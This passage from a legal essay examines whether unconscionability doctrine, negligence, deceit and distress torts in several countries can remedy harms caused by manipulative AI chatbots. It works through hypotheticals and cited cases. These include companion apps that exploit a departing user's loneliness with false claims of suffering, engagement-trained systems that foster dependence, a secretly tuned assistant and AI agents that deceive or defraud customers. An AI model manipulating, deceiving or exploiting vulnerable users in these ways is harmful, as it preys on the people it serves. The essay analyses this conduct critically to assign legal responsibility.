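Canada also requires both halves, but its Supreme Court has made them easier to prove. David Heller delivered food in Toronto for Uber, whose standard contract sent any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting an arbitration cost US$14,500, and Law360 Canada's *SCC Uber decision provides clear guidance on unconscionability* points out that the agreement did not disclose this fee. In *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020), seven of the nine judges held the clause unconscionable. Under their test, a claimant must show unequal bargaining power and an improvident bargain. CIPPIC's *Supreme Court Rules in Favour of Contractual Fairness and Access to Justice* describes an improvident bargain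 as one that unduly benefits the stronger party or unduly disadvantages the weaker.

An Ontario court had inferred that Uber chose the clause knowingly, to take advantage of its drivers. The majority did not require such an intention, although it may be strong evidence, according to Davies' *Canada Top Court Invalidates Uber Arbitration*. A chatbot user therefore would not have to prove what anyone at the company knew. He would still have to show a bad bargain, and $4,000 of extras that he enjoyed may not be one, although a court could more easily call it improvident if he was living on very little.

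### Special disadvantage

In the Australian case of *Blomley v Ryan* (1956), an elderly farmer weakened by heavy drinking had sold his property too cheaply. Justice Fullagar listed the kinds of weakness that had led courts to intervene, including poverty, sickness, age, drunkenness, illiteracy and a lack of advice where it was needed. The High Court built on this in *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). An elderly couple with limited English had mortgaged property to guarantee the debts of their son's company. The company was insolvent, and the bank had helped it look prosperous by choosing which of its cheques to honour. The Court set the guarantee aside. Justice Mason's version of the test required that the weaker party be at a special disadvantage in dealing with the stronger party, and that the stronger party take unfair advantage of it.

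In *The Amadio Principle Four Decades On* (2025), Bigwood, Ridge and Paterson emphasise that this test concerns only how the parties came to make the deal. Unfair terms can help show that one side was weak and that the other exploited the weakness, but the claimant does not have to prove that the terms were unfair. A man who paid the usual price for his extras could therefore win in Australia if his loneliness counted as a special disadvantage.

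Loneliness is not on Justice Fullagar's list of special disadvantages, although the list was never meant to be complete. Loneliness alone probably would not count, since a lonely man can usually judge whether he wants a $100 upgrade. Emotional dependence is a stronger candidate. In *Louth v Diprose* (1992), a solicitor bought a house for a woman he was infatuated with after she told him that she was about to be evicted and would kill herself if it happened. Her story was largely untrue. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose* describes how she manufactured an "atmosphere of crisis" while he was emotionally dependent on her. The High Court let him have the house back. Grossi (2018), in *Love as a Disadvantage in Law*, reads the decision as treating love itself as a special disadvantage. The app in THE PURCHASE does something similar when it tells a departing user about suffering that does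 not exist, though it asks for much less money.

The company would rely on *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2013). Harry Kakavas had a long history of problem gambling and lost $20.5 million at a Melbourne casino that had made special efforts to attract him. The High Court held that he was not at a special disadvantage, because he could stay away from the casino if he chose, and that he looked no more vulnerable than its other high rollers. A companion app's operator can likewise argue that the user could have deleted the app. But the user had just announced that he was leaving, and the app made its appeals in response.

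A chatbot may also create the weakness that it exploits. DiPaola and Calo, in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, object that the law tends to treat vulnerability as a fixed status belonging to groups such as children or people with disabilities. They describe it instead as a layer that circumstances can add to anyone, and that designers can add on purpose. In 2023 the companion app Replika stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic conversation, apparently in response to an order from Italy's data protection authority. Users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. The product had evidently made some of them dependent on it.

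Under the Australian test, the weakness must exist when the parties make the deal, but it need not exist before they meet. The bank in *Amadio* had helped to give the couple a false picture of their son's business, and in *Louth* the woman invented the crisis. This could matter in THE PURCHASE if the user paid the $4,000 in forty payments over six months. He may have been merely lonely at the first payment and dependent on the app by the last. A court could then undo the later payments and let the earlier ones stand.

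A harder case is a system that finds a different weakness in every user. Whether a weakness is "special" depends on comparing the weaker party with the stronger one, so even a common weakness might qualify if the company could see it and the user could not. But as Bigwood and colleagues observe, inequality, however serious, is not enough by itself. The weakness has to impair the person's ability to protect their own interests in the transaction. Retailers routinely exploit shoppers' feeling that $9.99 is much less than $10, but those shoppers can still protect their own interests.

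The user in THE HABIT may be as dependent as the user in THE PURCHASE, but the doctrine applies to transactions, and he has not yet made one that he could challenge. He would have an arguable claim if he paid $20 a month for the chats and kept renewing because he found it hard to do without them.

### When no employee knew

In *Kakavas*, the High Court required either actual knowledge of the other party's weakness or wilful blindness to it, which means deliberately avoiding that knowledge. "Heedlessness of, or indifference to, the best interests of the other party" was not enough. On Klenk's account, indifference to a person's reasons makes influence manipulative, but under *Kakavas* a company can plead indifference as a defence.

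Australian judges disagree about how strict the rule is. In *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), the High Court went back to asking whether the stronger party "knew or ought to have known" of the weakness, without overruling *Kakavas*. In *Stubbings v Jams 2 Pty Ltd* (2022), a lender's solicitor avoided asking about the finances of a man who had no income and could not repay. The lender relied instead on certificates saying he had received advice, and the Court set the loan's securities aside. A company might look wilfully blind in the same way if it kept its staff from finding out which users its app was pressuring, but not if it had never thought about the matter.

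Bigwood and colleagues attribute the problem to the courts' requirement of exploitation, which is something a person does knowingly or recklessly. They write that "there can be no 'exploitation' without a human 'exploiter'", and although they were not writing about AI, a company could quote the line in its defence. They conclude that exploitation is the wrong basis for the doctrine and would replace it with "transactional neglect", so that a court could undo a deal if the stronger party ought to have known of the other's weakness and carelessly failed to take reasonable precautions. They argue that this explains *Amadio* better, since the bank failed to make sure that the couple understood what they were signing but did not prey on them.

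Transactional neglect would suit chatbots well, because a company can fairly cheaply program an app not to sell anything to a user who is begging it not to be sad. The usual objection is that nobody could rely on a contract if carelessness alone could undo it. Bigwood and colleagues reply that the special disadvantage requirement already excludes weak claims, and that Kakavas would have lost on that ground whatever the casino knew. But they accept that lower courts cannot adopt their proposal while his case remains binding.

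If only human knowledge counts, a company that replaces staff with software could be treated as knowing less about its customers, even as it collects more data about them. The bank in *Amadio* knew what its branch manager knew. If a chatbot had handled the guarantee, the bank's computers would have held the same information, but no person would have considered it.

Singapore's Court of Appeal dealt with a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had mistakenly exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the majority looked at what its programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. On that approach, the designers in THE PURCHASE knew that people who feared abandonment would use their app, but not that this man would. The designers in THE HABIT may have known nothing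 that would help his claim.

### Objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from the premise that AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do. If liability depends on intention, companies may escape it by using AI. They therefore want courts to presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and to hold the people and companies behind it to objective standards such as reasonable care. In their view, using an AI agent instead of a human one should not reduce a company's duty.

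The last point settles THE PURCHASE fairly easily. Suppose a customer told a human salesman that he was lonely, and the salesman pleaded with him not to leave and then sold him something. The salesman would know of the customer's weakness, and his employer could not keep the money by saying that head office had never heard of the customer. If the app had the same conversation, the company should be in the same position, whether or not anyone had designed the pleading.

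In THE HABIT, the court would ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen that training for engagement might make some users dependent, and what it would have done about it. For defamation, Ayres and Balkin say a developer's equivalent duties are to choose training material carefully, test the model, filter harmful output and keep updating the safeguards. A company that trains for engagement could test for compulsive use and set limits. If it had done neither, the user would have an argument for undoing his renewals, even though nobody intended to make him dependent.

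Their case for objective standards is less complete for contracts than for speech. They explain that the law sometimes requires proof of a guilty mind to protect human liberty, since people who fear liability may keep valuable ideas to themselves. Software has no such liberty to protect. But the knowledge requirement in unconscionable dealing also protects the security of bargains. A seller who cannot tell which sales a court will later undo may raise prices or turn lonely customers away, whether a person or a chatbot makes the sale. The argument for protecting the seller is weaker, though, when its own records describe the customer's state of mind in detail. In any case, an Australian court that adopted the objective approach would be adopting something very close to transactional neglect, which would conflict with *Kakavas*.

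### Reading a company's mind from its systems

A second answer keeps the requirement of knowledge but looks for it in the company's systems. Under the theory of "systems intentionality", set out by Bant (2025) in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, a company shows what it knows and intends through the policies, practices and automated processes that it actually uses. Bant compares the company to a cook following a recipe. Anyone watching can tell that the cook means to bake a cake, even if a machine beats the eggs or a bored helper folds in the flour. The cook must also know the main steps, since otherwise the cake would be an accident. In the same way, courts should assume that a company knows the critical features of its systems, and should leave it to the company to prove a mistake. That claim becomes less believable if the company keeps using a system that repeatedly produces results it says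 it did not intend, like a cook who claims to be making a cake but produces pancakes every week and never changes the recipe.

The theory received judicial support in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), a High Court of Australia case under section 21 of the Australian Consumer Law, which forbids unconscionable conduct in connection with the supply of goods or services. A college whose students paid with government loans had dropped two safeguards. It stopped calling new students recruited by agents to check that they really wanted to enrol, and it stopped withdrawing inactive students before they owed any fees. Enrolments rose, and so did the number of people with debts for courses they did not take. The judges unanimously found this unconscionable. Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*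 notes that they did so without evidence that the decision makers had wanted students to come to harm.

In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters* (2024), Bant told general readers that the High Court had found that companies think and act through their systems. Bant's later article is more cautious. Two of the seven judges, Justices Gordon and Edelman, endorsed this kind of reasoning, two others arguably agreed with Justice Gordon, and much depends on how later courts read these judgments. Justice Edelman also referred to systems built with the authority of the company's senior people. Bant worries that this condition would let a company deny responsibility for long-standing practices by saying its senior officers did not know of them. A company could say the same about a tactic a model learned in training.

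The theory works well for THE PURCHASE. The company built a system to recognise users who fear abandonment and to appeal to that fear when they try to leave, and the system did so. A thief who tries every car door in a street intends to rob whoever left theirs unlocked, and the company could likewise intend to target this user without knowing their name. A court would still have to go further than *Productivity Partners*, which concerned a risk to a whole class of students, and hold that a company using a system to find vulnerable customers has knowledge of each one the system finds.

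THE HABIT exposes a gap in the comparison with a recipe. A cook has to know the steps, whereas a company can choose a target, such as longer chats, and train a system that reliably reaches it without anyone knowing beforehand how it will do so. The college's position was different because it had installed the safeguards against a risk it already understood.

Bant would have a court examine the choices that the company did make, including its targets, its default settings and its response to results. Evidence of that response strengthens the user's case in THE HABIT over time. In the first month, the company can plausibly say that it expected people to enjoy the product and did not expect anyone to lose touch with friends. That explanation is much less convincing after six months in which its usage reports have shown some people chatting late into every night and it has not changed the training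 target. The user might therefore recover his later subscription payments, though not the first few.

### Intention as function

*The Phantom Agent* (2026), by Gervais and Nay, argues more broadly that the law has never treated intention as simply a report of someone's state of mind. Courts infer it from conduct, and they attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Contract statutes already allow software to make binding agreements that no human has reviewed, and the decision to use the software supplies the necessary intention. A companion app's operator relies on rules like these to hold a user to his purchases, so it is in a poor position to object if a court treats the way the software handled his loneliness as the company's own conduct.

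Gervais and Nay separate legal status from attribution. A court could treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular purpose without making the system a legal person, and would still hold only people and companies responsible. They propose five factors: how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its designers built it to inspire reliance, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and whether the company uses it in a risky setting or with vulnerable people. The same behaviour could count as intentional in a contract case but not in a criminal one. This flexibility makes sense for unconscionable dealing, because an order to return $4,000 needs less justification than a prison sentence.

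Gervais and Nay gave an AI agent a programming task fifty times and sabotaged it with missing files, permission errors and other faults to test the agent's persistence. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and hardly ever just repeated a command that had failed. A court might treat such behaviour in a human defendant as evidence of purpose. The experiment is less informative about THE HABIT, because the experimenters gave the agent its goal, while the user complains that the system found a way of keeping him that nobody had asked for. Carroll and colleagues suggest a test with simulated users, which would be more useful to him.

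THE PURCHASE scores highly on most of the five factors. THE HABIT also scores surprisingly well, because the system chose its own tactics, kept adjusting them to prolong the chats and encouraged the user to rely on it, and the company probably cannot explain exactly how it did so. Under Bant's approach, a company's ignorance of what its model has learned could support a defence of mistake. Gervais and Nay would instead let a court draw an adverse inference from the company's failure to explain a system it controls.

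But intention is not the same as knowledge. A system can persistently pursue longer chats without registering that any particular user is vulnerable, and in Australia the claimant must show that the stronger party knew of his special disadvantage. One way to fill this gap could be to ask whether the system treats dependent users differently from everyone else. A model trained on simulated users' approval has already learned to behave harmfully only towards those who would reward it. If the system in THE HABIT had learned to press hardest on isolated people, one could fairly say that it had identified their weakness and used it. If it sent everyone the same cheerful messages and some people became hooked, it would be hard to say that it had exploited this user's disadvantage, even if it was trying to keep him chatting.

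### What a court could order

In the United States, unconscionability is mainly a defence. It lets a customer refuse to pay what he still owes, but does little to help him recover what he has already paid. The couple in *Jones* kept the freezer and stopped paying, but they did not get back the roughly $600 they had already paid. In *Cowin Equipment v. General Motors* (1984), a federal appeals court held that section 2-302 does not support a claim for damages. The user in THE PURCHASE paid at once through his phone, so he would need a separate ground for repayment, or a consumer statute that provides one, to recover his $4,000.

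An Australian court of equity can undo the transaction and order repayment, and it can do so on terms that are fair to the other side. In *Bridgewater v Leahy* (1998), the High Court of Australia set aside a deed that forgave a debt, but it made an allowance for the people who had benefited from the deed. The company in THE PURCHASE might therefore keep something for the extras, as in undue influence cases. If the user in THE HABIT renewed a $20 subscription, he could expect at most the return of some of those payments.

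Section 21 offers more. A court can award damages or compensation for loss, change the contract or forbid the conduct, and it can impose a penalty in a case brought by the regulator. The section can apply to a system of conduct even if nobody identifies a particular victim, which avoids the problem of proving which of thirty buyers the message swayed. According to JD Supra's *Unconscionable conduct under the spotlight*, an Australian appeal court has accepted that the section does not require a special disadvantage, but the High Court has yet to settle the point.

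This breadth creates uncertainty. *Birds and unconscionability* (barnoldlaw, 2024) quotes Justice Edelman recalling the complaint that unconscionability is no more useful a concept than "small brown bird" is to an ornithologist. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Kobelt* (2019), the High Court held by four to three that a shopkeeper had not acted unconscionably by selling goods on credit to Aboriginal customers and keeping their bank cards and PINs as security. The designer of a companion app could reasonably be unsure whether a sad goodbye from the app would count as unconscionable.

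Section 21 could even apply to THE BELIEF, because an operator that secretly tunes its assistant is arguably acting unconscionably in supplying a service. The regulator could ask a court to stop the practice and fine the company. The voter's claim for damages would fail unless she could show loss or damage.

The voter's position is worse in equity, and not only because she bought nothing. Bigwood and colleagues maintain that a stronger party has no true duty to protect the weaker one from being exploited. If it takes no precautions, it risks losing the benefit of the deal, but the weaker party has no separate right to sue over the failure. Bigwood and colleagues are replying to Ying Khai Liew and Debbie Yu, who find a positive duty to help in the Australian cases. On Liew and Yu's reading, exploitation would look more like a wrong in itself, but the doctrine still applies only to transactions,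 and the voter has not made one.

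## Negligence, fraud and losses that are only financial or emotional

Equity could do little for the voter in THE BELIEF because she had made no deal that a court could undo. Negligence requires no deal, so a driver who carelessly injures a cyclist must compensate him even if they have never met and she meant no harm. But she usually owes nothing to his employer, who loses a week's sales while he is in hospital, or to the friend who lies awake worrying about him. Courts presume that people must take reasonable care not to injure other people's bodies or property, but they don't presume the same for purely financial loss or distress. A claimant who has suffered only those has to find an exception.

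### Lost money

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or property. If a cyclist breaks his arm and misses work, his employer's lost sales are pure economic loss, but his lost wages are not, because they result from his injury.

The classic American case is *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927). According to Quimbee's account of the case, a dry dock dropped a propeller it was fitting to a ship, and the accident kept the ship out of service for two weeks. The people who had hired the ship sued for the time they lost, but the US Supreme Court rejected their claim. The dry dock had already settled with the ship's owners, and it had not known about the hire contract until the delay began. It had wronged the owners, but that did not give a claim to everyone who had a contract with them.

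In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had carelessly certified the accounts of an insolvent company, and a lender relied on the certificate and lost its money. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court rejected the lender's negligence claim. He reasoned that allowing such claims might expose accountants, for a careless slip, to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class" (quoted in EBSCO's *Ultramares Case Establishes Liability for Auditors*). The accountants were liable for an honest but careless mistake only to the client who had hired them, though the lender could still sue for fraud.

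Courts still follow the rule. In 2015, a leak from an underground gas storage facility near Los Angeles forced about 15,000 people from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The businesses sought compensation for every business within five miles. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*, Cuéllar (2019), writing for the state's Supreme Court, saw no reason to compensate a shop 4.9 miles away but not one 5.1 miles away, and did not know how to treat claims by the shops' suppliers and employees.

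The American Law Institute takes the same position in its Restatement (Third) on economic harm. Cuéllar quotes a draft stating that there is "no general duty to avoid the unintentional infliction of economic loss". In *The Economic Loss Rule*, Farnsworth, the Restatement's lead author, calls the growth of this rule the most important development in American tort law in a generation, and also the most confusing, because states draw the rule's boundaries in different places.

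### When the company talks to its own user

The usual reasons for limiting negligence claims over purely financial or emotional loss come from cases between strangers, and not all of them apply to a company that talks directly to its own customers.

The main worry is indeterminate liability. A crash in a tunnel injures a few people and delays thousands, whose employers or customers also lose something. If the careless driver had to pay them all, her liability would be far out of proportion to her fault, and people might give up useful activities to avoid the risk. In THE PURCHASE, though, the company has a list of its users and a record of what each one paid. The man lost the $4,000 that the company charged him. If it had to repay every user it had manipulated into buying extras, the total could not exceed what it had earned from extras. Cuéllar expressly left open whether the line-drawing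 problems of the gas leak persist in cyberspace.

The worry about unpredictable liability is much more serious when a chatbot influences what people do outside the service. An assistant that costs $20 a month may advise its users on mortgages, pensions and whether to leave their jobs. The company would know which users had a claim, but it could not predict how much they might lose or how long a changed belief would affect their decisions.

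Another reason is that people can bargain over financial risks in advance, and negligence law should not upset what they agreed. The ship's hirers could have asked the owners for a discount in case of delay, and the lender could have paid for its own audit. This reason looks stronger when the parties deal directly with each other. With some exceptions, Section 3 of the Restatement bars negligence claims for economic loss that one party to a contract causes another in negotiating or performing it. The terms a chatbot's user accepted probably also limit the company's liability.

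But people can bargain only over risks they know about. The man in THE PURCHASE could not have asked for a lower price in exchange for accepting appeals to his fear of abandonment, because he didn't know the company had designed any. The company's better argument is that contract law and equity already have rules about unfair ways of getting someone to agree, and a negligence claim would let him avoid the limits of those rules.

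The remaining reason is that victims can often spread these losses more cheaply than defendants can. Cuéllar relies on a federal appeals court's decision about a chemical spill near the mouth of the Mississippi. A bait shop can estimate what a month's closure would cost and insure against it, whereas an insurer can hardly set a premium for a shipowner who might have to compensate everyone harmed along a whole coast. Chatbot users, however, cannot buy insurance against manipulation, and an insurer that tried to offer it would struggle to tell manipulated customers from those who regretted a purchase. The chatbot company can spread the cost by adding a few cents to every subscription.

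Nockleby (2020) criticises the gas-leak decision on similar grounds, arguing that reasoning that suits a blocked tunnel, where thousands of people lose a little, should not protect a grossly negligent company that destroys the livelihoods of a whole community. A companion app that takes thousands of dollars from each of a few lonely users is more like the second case. The reasons for the limit are therefore weak in THE PURCHASE, but a trial judge still has to apply it and will want to know which exception the claimant relies on.

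### Careless advice

In California the main exception is a "special relationship", which usually means that the defendant mishandled a transaction intended to benefit the claimant. Cuéllar gives the example of a notary who prepared a will so badly that its intended beneficiary lost her inheritance. She could sue even though she was not the notary's client.

English law has a broader exception, from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency was about to spend its own money on behalf of a client and wanted to know whether the client could repay it. The client's bank replied that it could, and the agency lost about £17,000 when the client failed. The House of Lords held that someone who gives information or advice can owe a duty of care if they assume responsibility for it and the other person reasonably relies on it. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given its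 reply "without responsibility".

A Canadian tribunal applied a similar rule to a chatbot in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's answers, and awarded him about C$650. Wong, in the magazine *Counsel*, says this is apparently the only decision directly on the point, and notes that the tribunal cited no authority for the duty of care.

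English lawyers expect a similar result. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement on accidental harm from AI drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a business that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf could be liable for the chatbot's false statements. The court would look for carelessness in how the business designed, tested and deployed the chatbot. A business that merely passes on text labelled as AI output, without knowing anything about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

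A company could therefore try a modern version of the bank's disclaimer. Wong doubts that a general warning should be enough, because a human adviser who charged for detailed medical advice could not escape all responsibility by giving one. But it would also be wrong to hold a company to everything its chatbot says about its own abilities, since users can trick chatbots into saying almost anything. A court would probably look at the company's purpose in offering the chatbot. If the company advertised an "intelligent assistant", the standard might be that of a competent human secretary.

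The purpose of the advice also limits which losses the adviser is liable for. Lord Hoffmann's example is a doctor who carelessly tells a mountaineer that his knee is sound. The mountaineer goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled, and an avalanche injures him. The doctor is not liable, because the advice was only about the knee. By the same reasoning, an assistant that offers to compare flights might be liable if the user overpays for a ticket, but not if the user feels lonely after arriving.

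Negligent misstatement normally requires a false statement. However, English courts have extended *Hedley Byrne* to professional services, and an adviser can serve a client badly without saying anything untrue. For example, a financial adviser who describes the real advantages of one fund and never mentions a cheaper one has given poor advice. This extension is the most useful part of negligence law for people whom a chatbot has steered towards a sponsor's product. It does not help the man in THE PURCHASE, because an app's messages begging him to stay are not advice. The voter in THE BELIEF received arguably poor advice, but she lost no money by it.

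### Deceit

A defendant commits deceit, the tort of fraud, by making a false statement that they know is false, or don't care whether it is true, and intending the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must rely on the statement and suffer loss as a result. Pure economic loss is enough, because liability for lying is seldom out of proportion to fault, and people don't make contracts on the understanding that the other side may lie.

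The tort covers lies about feelings and intentions as well as about goods. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), a company's directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to expand the business when they really wanted to pay off urgent debts. Lord Justice Bowen held that this was a false statement of fact, because the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". The lender had also misunderstood what security he would get, but he still won because the lie only had to be one of the things that influenced him. That rule would help the man in THE PURCHASE, who may have had several reasons for paying.

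Suppose the app told him it would be heartbroken if he left. The company presumably does not believe its software can feel heartbreak, so the statement is false and the company knows it. The company will reply that he did not believe it either. People cry at films without thinking anyone has died, and he may have felt guilty about leaving a character he knew was fictional. If he did believe the app would suffer, he has a real claim. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that a developer or user can be liable in deceit for a chatbot's false output only if they intended the chatbot to produce it, or were reckless about its truth, and intended someone to believe it. A company that designed the appeals would have difficulty denying that it intended the chatbot to make them.

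The company could avoid the problem by removing false statements from the app's script. "You'll be on your own again tonight" is true, and may frighten a lonely man more than a claim about the app's feelings. An app can also use guilt, flattery, good timing or omission without saying anything false. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, the chatbots that promoted sponsored books seldom lied. Silence is generally not deceit unless the speaker has a duty to disclose or has told a half-truth, which is a true statement that misleads because of what it omits.

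Lawyers for manipulated users will therefore look for a half-truth or an implied lie. An assistant that says it has "compared the options" implies that it compared them on their merits, which is false if its operator told it to favour a sponsor. The same argument works well in THE BELIEF, where the operator has secretly tuned an assistant that voters take to be neutral. But the claim in that case would still fail, because deceit requires loss.

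The falsity requirement lets manipulators escape liability if they are skilful enough to avoid false statements, but it also lets a judge check a statement against the facts and a designer check a script before launch. If courts dropped it, they would need another way to tell wrongful influence from good salesmanship. None of the philosophers' definitions is both as clear as the falsity requirement and wide enough to cover the manipulation it misses.

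### Distress

American negligence law compensates emotional distress alone in only a few situations. The claimant may recover if the defendant's carelessness put them in immediate physical danger, or if they saw it kill or seriously injure a close relative. Some relationships between claimant and defendant also allow recovery. For instance, an undertaker who mishandles a body may have to compensate the family for their distress.

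The reason is again indeterminate liability. When the California Supreme Court refused to let children sue for the loss of a disabled parent's companionship, Cuéllar recalls, it was concerned that injured people also have siblings, cousins, friends and colleagues who might sue too. That concern does not apply to a chatbot's own user, who is the person the company was dealing with. But courts have rarely allowed customers to recover for distress caused by carelessness. In *Gupta v. Asha Enterprises* (2011), a New Jersey restaurant deeply upset vegetarians by serving them meat, and the court held that the restaurant had no duty to avoid distressing them.

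A companion app's user has a better argument than a restaurant's customers. Section 47 of the Restatement (Third) on physical and emotional harm allows recovery for carelessness in a kind of activity or relationship that is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. A product that invites lonely people to fall in love with it seems to fit that description at least as well as a funeral business does. A court could accept this argument without creating a general duty to avoid upsetting people. The harm would still have to be serious, so an ordinary user's regret or embarrassment would not be enough.

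English negligence law generally requires a recognised psychiatric illness before it compensates emotional harm. A diagnosis gives courts a workable test, but it excludes people who are desperately unhappy without being ill, including the user in THE HABIT. Contract law is slightly more generous. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1972), a solicitor paid about £63 for a skiing holiday that the brochure had described as a lively house party. By the second week he was the only guest. The Court of Appeal awarded him £125 because the company had sold him enjoyment. A companion app sells comfort, so a broken promise of comfort might lead to a modest award, but the user would have to find such a promise in the app's terms or advertising.

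US law has a separate tort for intentionally or recklessly causing severe emotional distress by extreme and outrageous conduct, and the victim need not become ill. The Restatement (Second) sets a high threshold by requiring conduct "beyond all possible bounds of decency", which would make an ordinary person who heard the facts exclaim, "Outrageous!" Conduct can become outrageous because the defendant knows that the victim is unusually vulnerable, which helps the man in THE PURCHASE. But the people whom De Freitas and colleagues asked were fairly unwilling to say that a company deserved to be sued over its app's farewells, and a jury that felt the same way would not find the farewells outrageous.

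The English version began with *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), in which a man told a woman as a practical joke that her husband was lying injured with both legs broken, and the shock made her seriously ill. The UK Supreme Court restated the tort in *O v Rhodes* (2015), when it allowed a pianist to publish a memoir about being abused as a child after his son's mother tried to stop him. The defendant must direct unjustified words or conduct at the claimant, intending at least severe distress, and must cause physical harm or psychiatric illness. The company in THE PURCHASE would say that it meant to keep its customer and had no intention of distressing him. That may be true, although it designed the app to make him anxious about leaving.

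Harassment is a more promising claim in England because the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 allows damages for anxiety alone. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the company had repeatedly sent a former customer threatening letters about money she did not owe. It argued that she should not have taken them so seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument because people had programmed the computer. A company whose app sends a user forty pleading messages is also engaged in a course of conduct. But the conduct has to be oppressive, and a court might not find the messages oppressive if the user kept opening the app.

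### The escaped parrot

So far the defendant has been a company that meant to influence its users or carelessly gave them bad advice. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) considers cases where an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it, but nobody at the company intended it. The article is about foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most chatbots. It mostly defends negligence as the best body of tort law for governing their developers, but it also identifies what it calls a "remedial black hole".

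Suppose a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent, and the agent defrauds a customer. The customer cannot sue the agent, and she cannot sue the developer for deceit because nobody there meant to deceive her. A negligence claim fails too, because her loss is purely economic. A child who suffers severe distress after sexualised conversations with a chatbot is in much the same position. An innocent shopper detained by a malfunctioning security robot is too, because most courts protect people only against deliberate imprisonment.

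Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. One of the parrots escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets. A listener buys shares because of them and loses money. The trader is not liable, even if all this was foreseeable, because people have no general duty to protect strangers from pure economic loss. Existing doctrine treats the developer of the fraudulent sales agent the same way as the trader, although hardly anyone would think the two cases alike.

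The gap in liability is probably smaller for a company's own users than the parrot example suggests. The trader in that example never offered the parrot's services to anyone. A company that puts a chatbot on its website and invites customers to rely on it has done what the bank did in *Hedley Byrne*, but without the bank's disclaimer of responsibility. The gap is widest for a developer that supplies a model to another business and has no dealings with the victim.

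Ramakrishnan argues against filling the gap with a general duty to avoid causing severe distress or economic loss, because either duty would be far too wide. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model in August 2025, some users grieved as if a person had died. One wrote that the replacement was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Under a duty to avoid severe distress, a developer might have to pay damages for retiring an old model. Even a duty limited to economic loss from fraud would cover too much, because a programmer who taught a teenager to code could be sued if the teenager used those skills to commit fraud online.

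Another option is to hold the developer liable for its model's "torts", as an employer is liable for an employee's. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that the English statement rejects this because an AI system is not a legal person. Ramakrishnan's more practical objection is that such a rule would miss others who may be at fault, such as a testing firm that failed to notice the model's tendency to commit fraud. It would also direct attention to how the model behaved, when the important question is whether the developer took reasonable care. Product liability would fill part of the gap, but only where courts treat a model as a product.

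Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty, under which developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release AI agents that do things that would be intentional torts or crimes if a comparable human did them. The claimant would have to show that the developer had been careless, for example in testing the model, but not that anyone intended the result. If the model had clearly malfunctioned, that alone would be enough to let a jury decide whether the developer had been careless.

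The article offers several grounds for the duty. One is that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, so a court should not let them deny the responsibility. This is the weakest ground because, as Ramakrishnan concedes, few victims will have relied on those promises. The reply is that governments did rely on them, and might otherwise have regulated sooner. Another is that courts have created new torts before when the law fell behind widely shared ideas of right and wrong, as they did with privacy. A third is that courts have been more willing to protect people from economic loss when those people depend heavily on the defendant's care, and a user who cannot tell whether a chatbot is lying depends on whoever trained it.

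The last ground is that the developer made the agent and its tendencies, whereas the programming teacher did not make the teenager. In a 2023 case that Ramakrishnan cites, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The dissent objected that the loss was purely economic, but the bank knew or should have known from the employee's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A developer whose own tests have shown its model deceiving people is in a similar position, except that it also made the model, while the bank only hired the employee.

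Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes a rival framework that chooses liability rules based on what happened in the conversation. If the user followed the AI system's recommendations, Yao would apply the rules on negligent misrepresentation and professional malpractice. If the system drifted away from anything the user had authorised, Yao would apply strict product liability and the rules for employees who abandon their work for their own purposes. Yao would use the chat log to identify where the drift began. The framework is a sensible way to decide who should pay, but it does not expand the kinds of loss the law recognises, so it does little for a user who has lost no money and suffered no serious distress.

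### Where the borrowed duty stops

Ramakrishnan's duty removes the need to prove that the company intended the harm, but it covers manipulation only where a human who did the same thing would have committed an existing tort or crime.

In THE PURCHASE, the app can be compared to a companion whom the user hires by the hour. She commits deceit if she falsely tells him that she will break down unless he books more time, and he believes her and pays, but she probably commits no tort if she truthfully reminds him how lonely his evenings are. The same distinction would apply to the app. Because the company designed the app's appeals, the user could sue it for any lies in them without the new duty. The duty would make a difference if the model had learned during training to lie and the company had carelessly failed to notice.

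Even then, the user would have to show that his reliance on the lie was reasonable. Ramakrishnan would keep this requirement for fraud by chatbots, at least at first, because a duty to protect people from unreasonable reliance might again lead to indeterminate liability. The company would argue that no reasonable person thinks software can break down emotionally. That argument would work best against the users who had become most attached to the app, since they are the most likely to have believed the lie.

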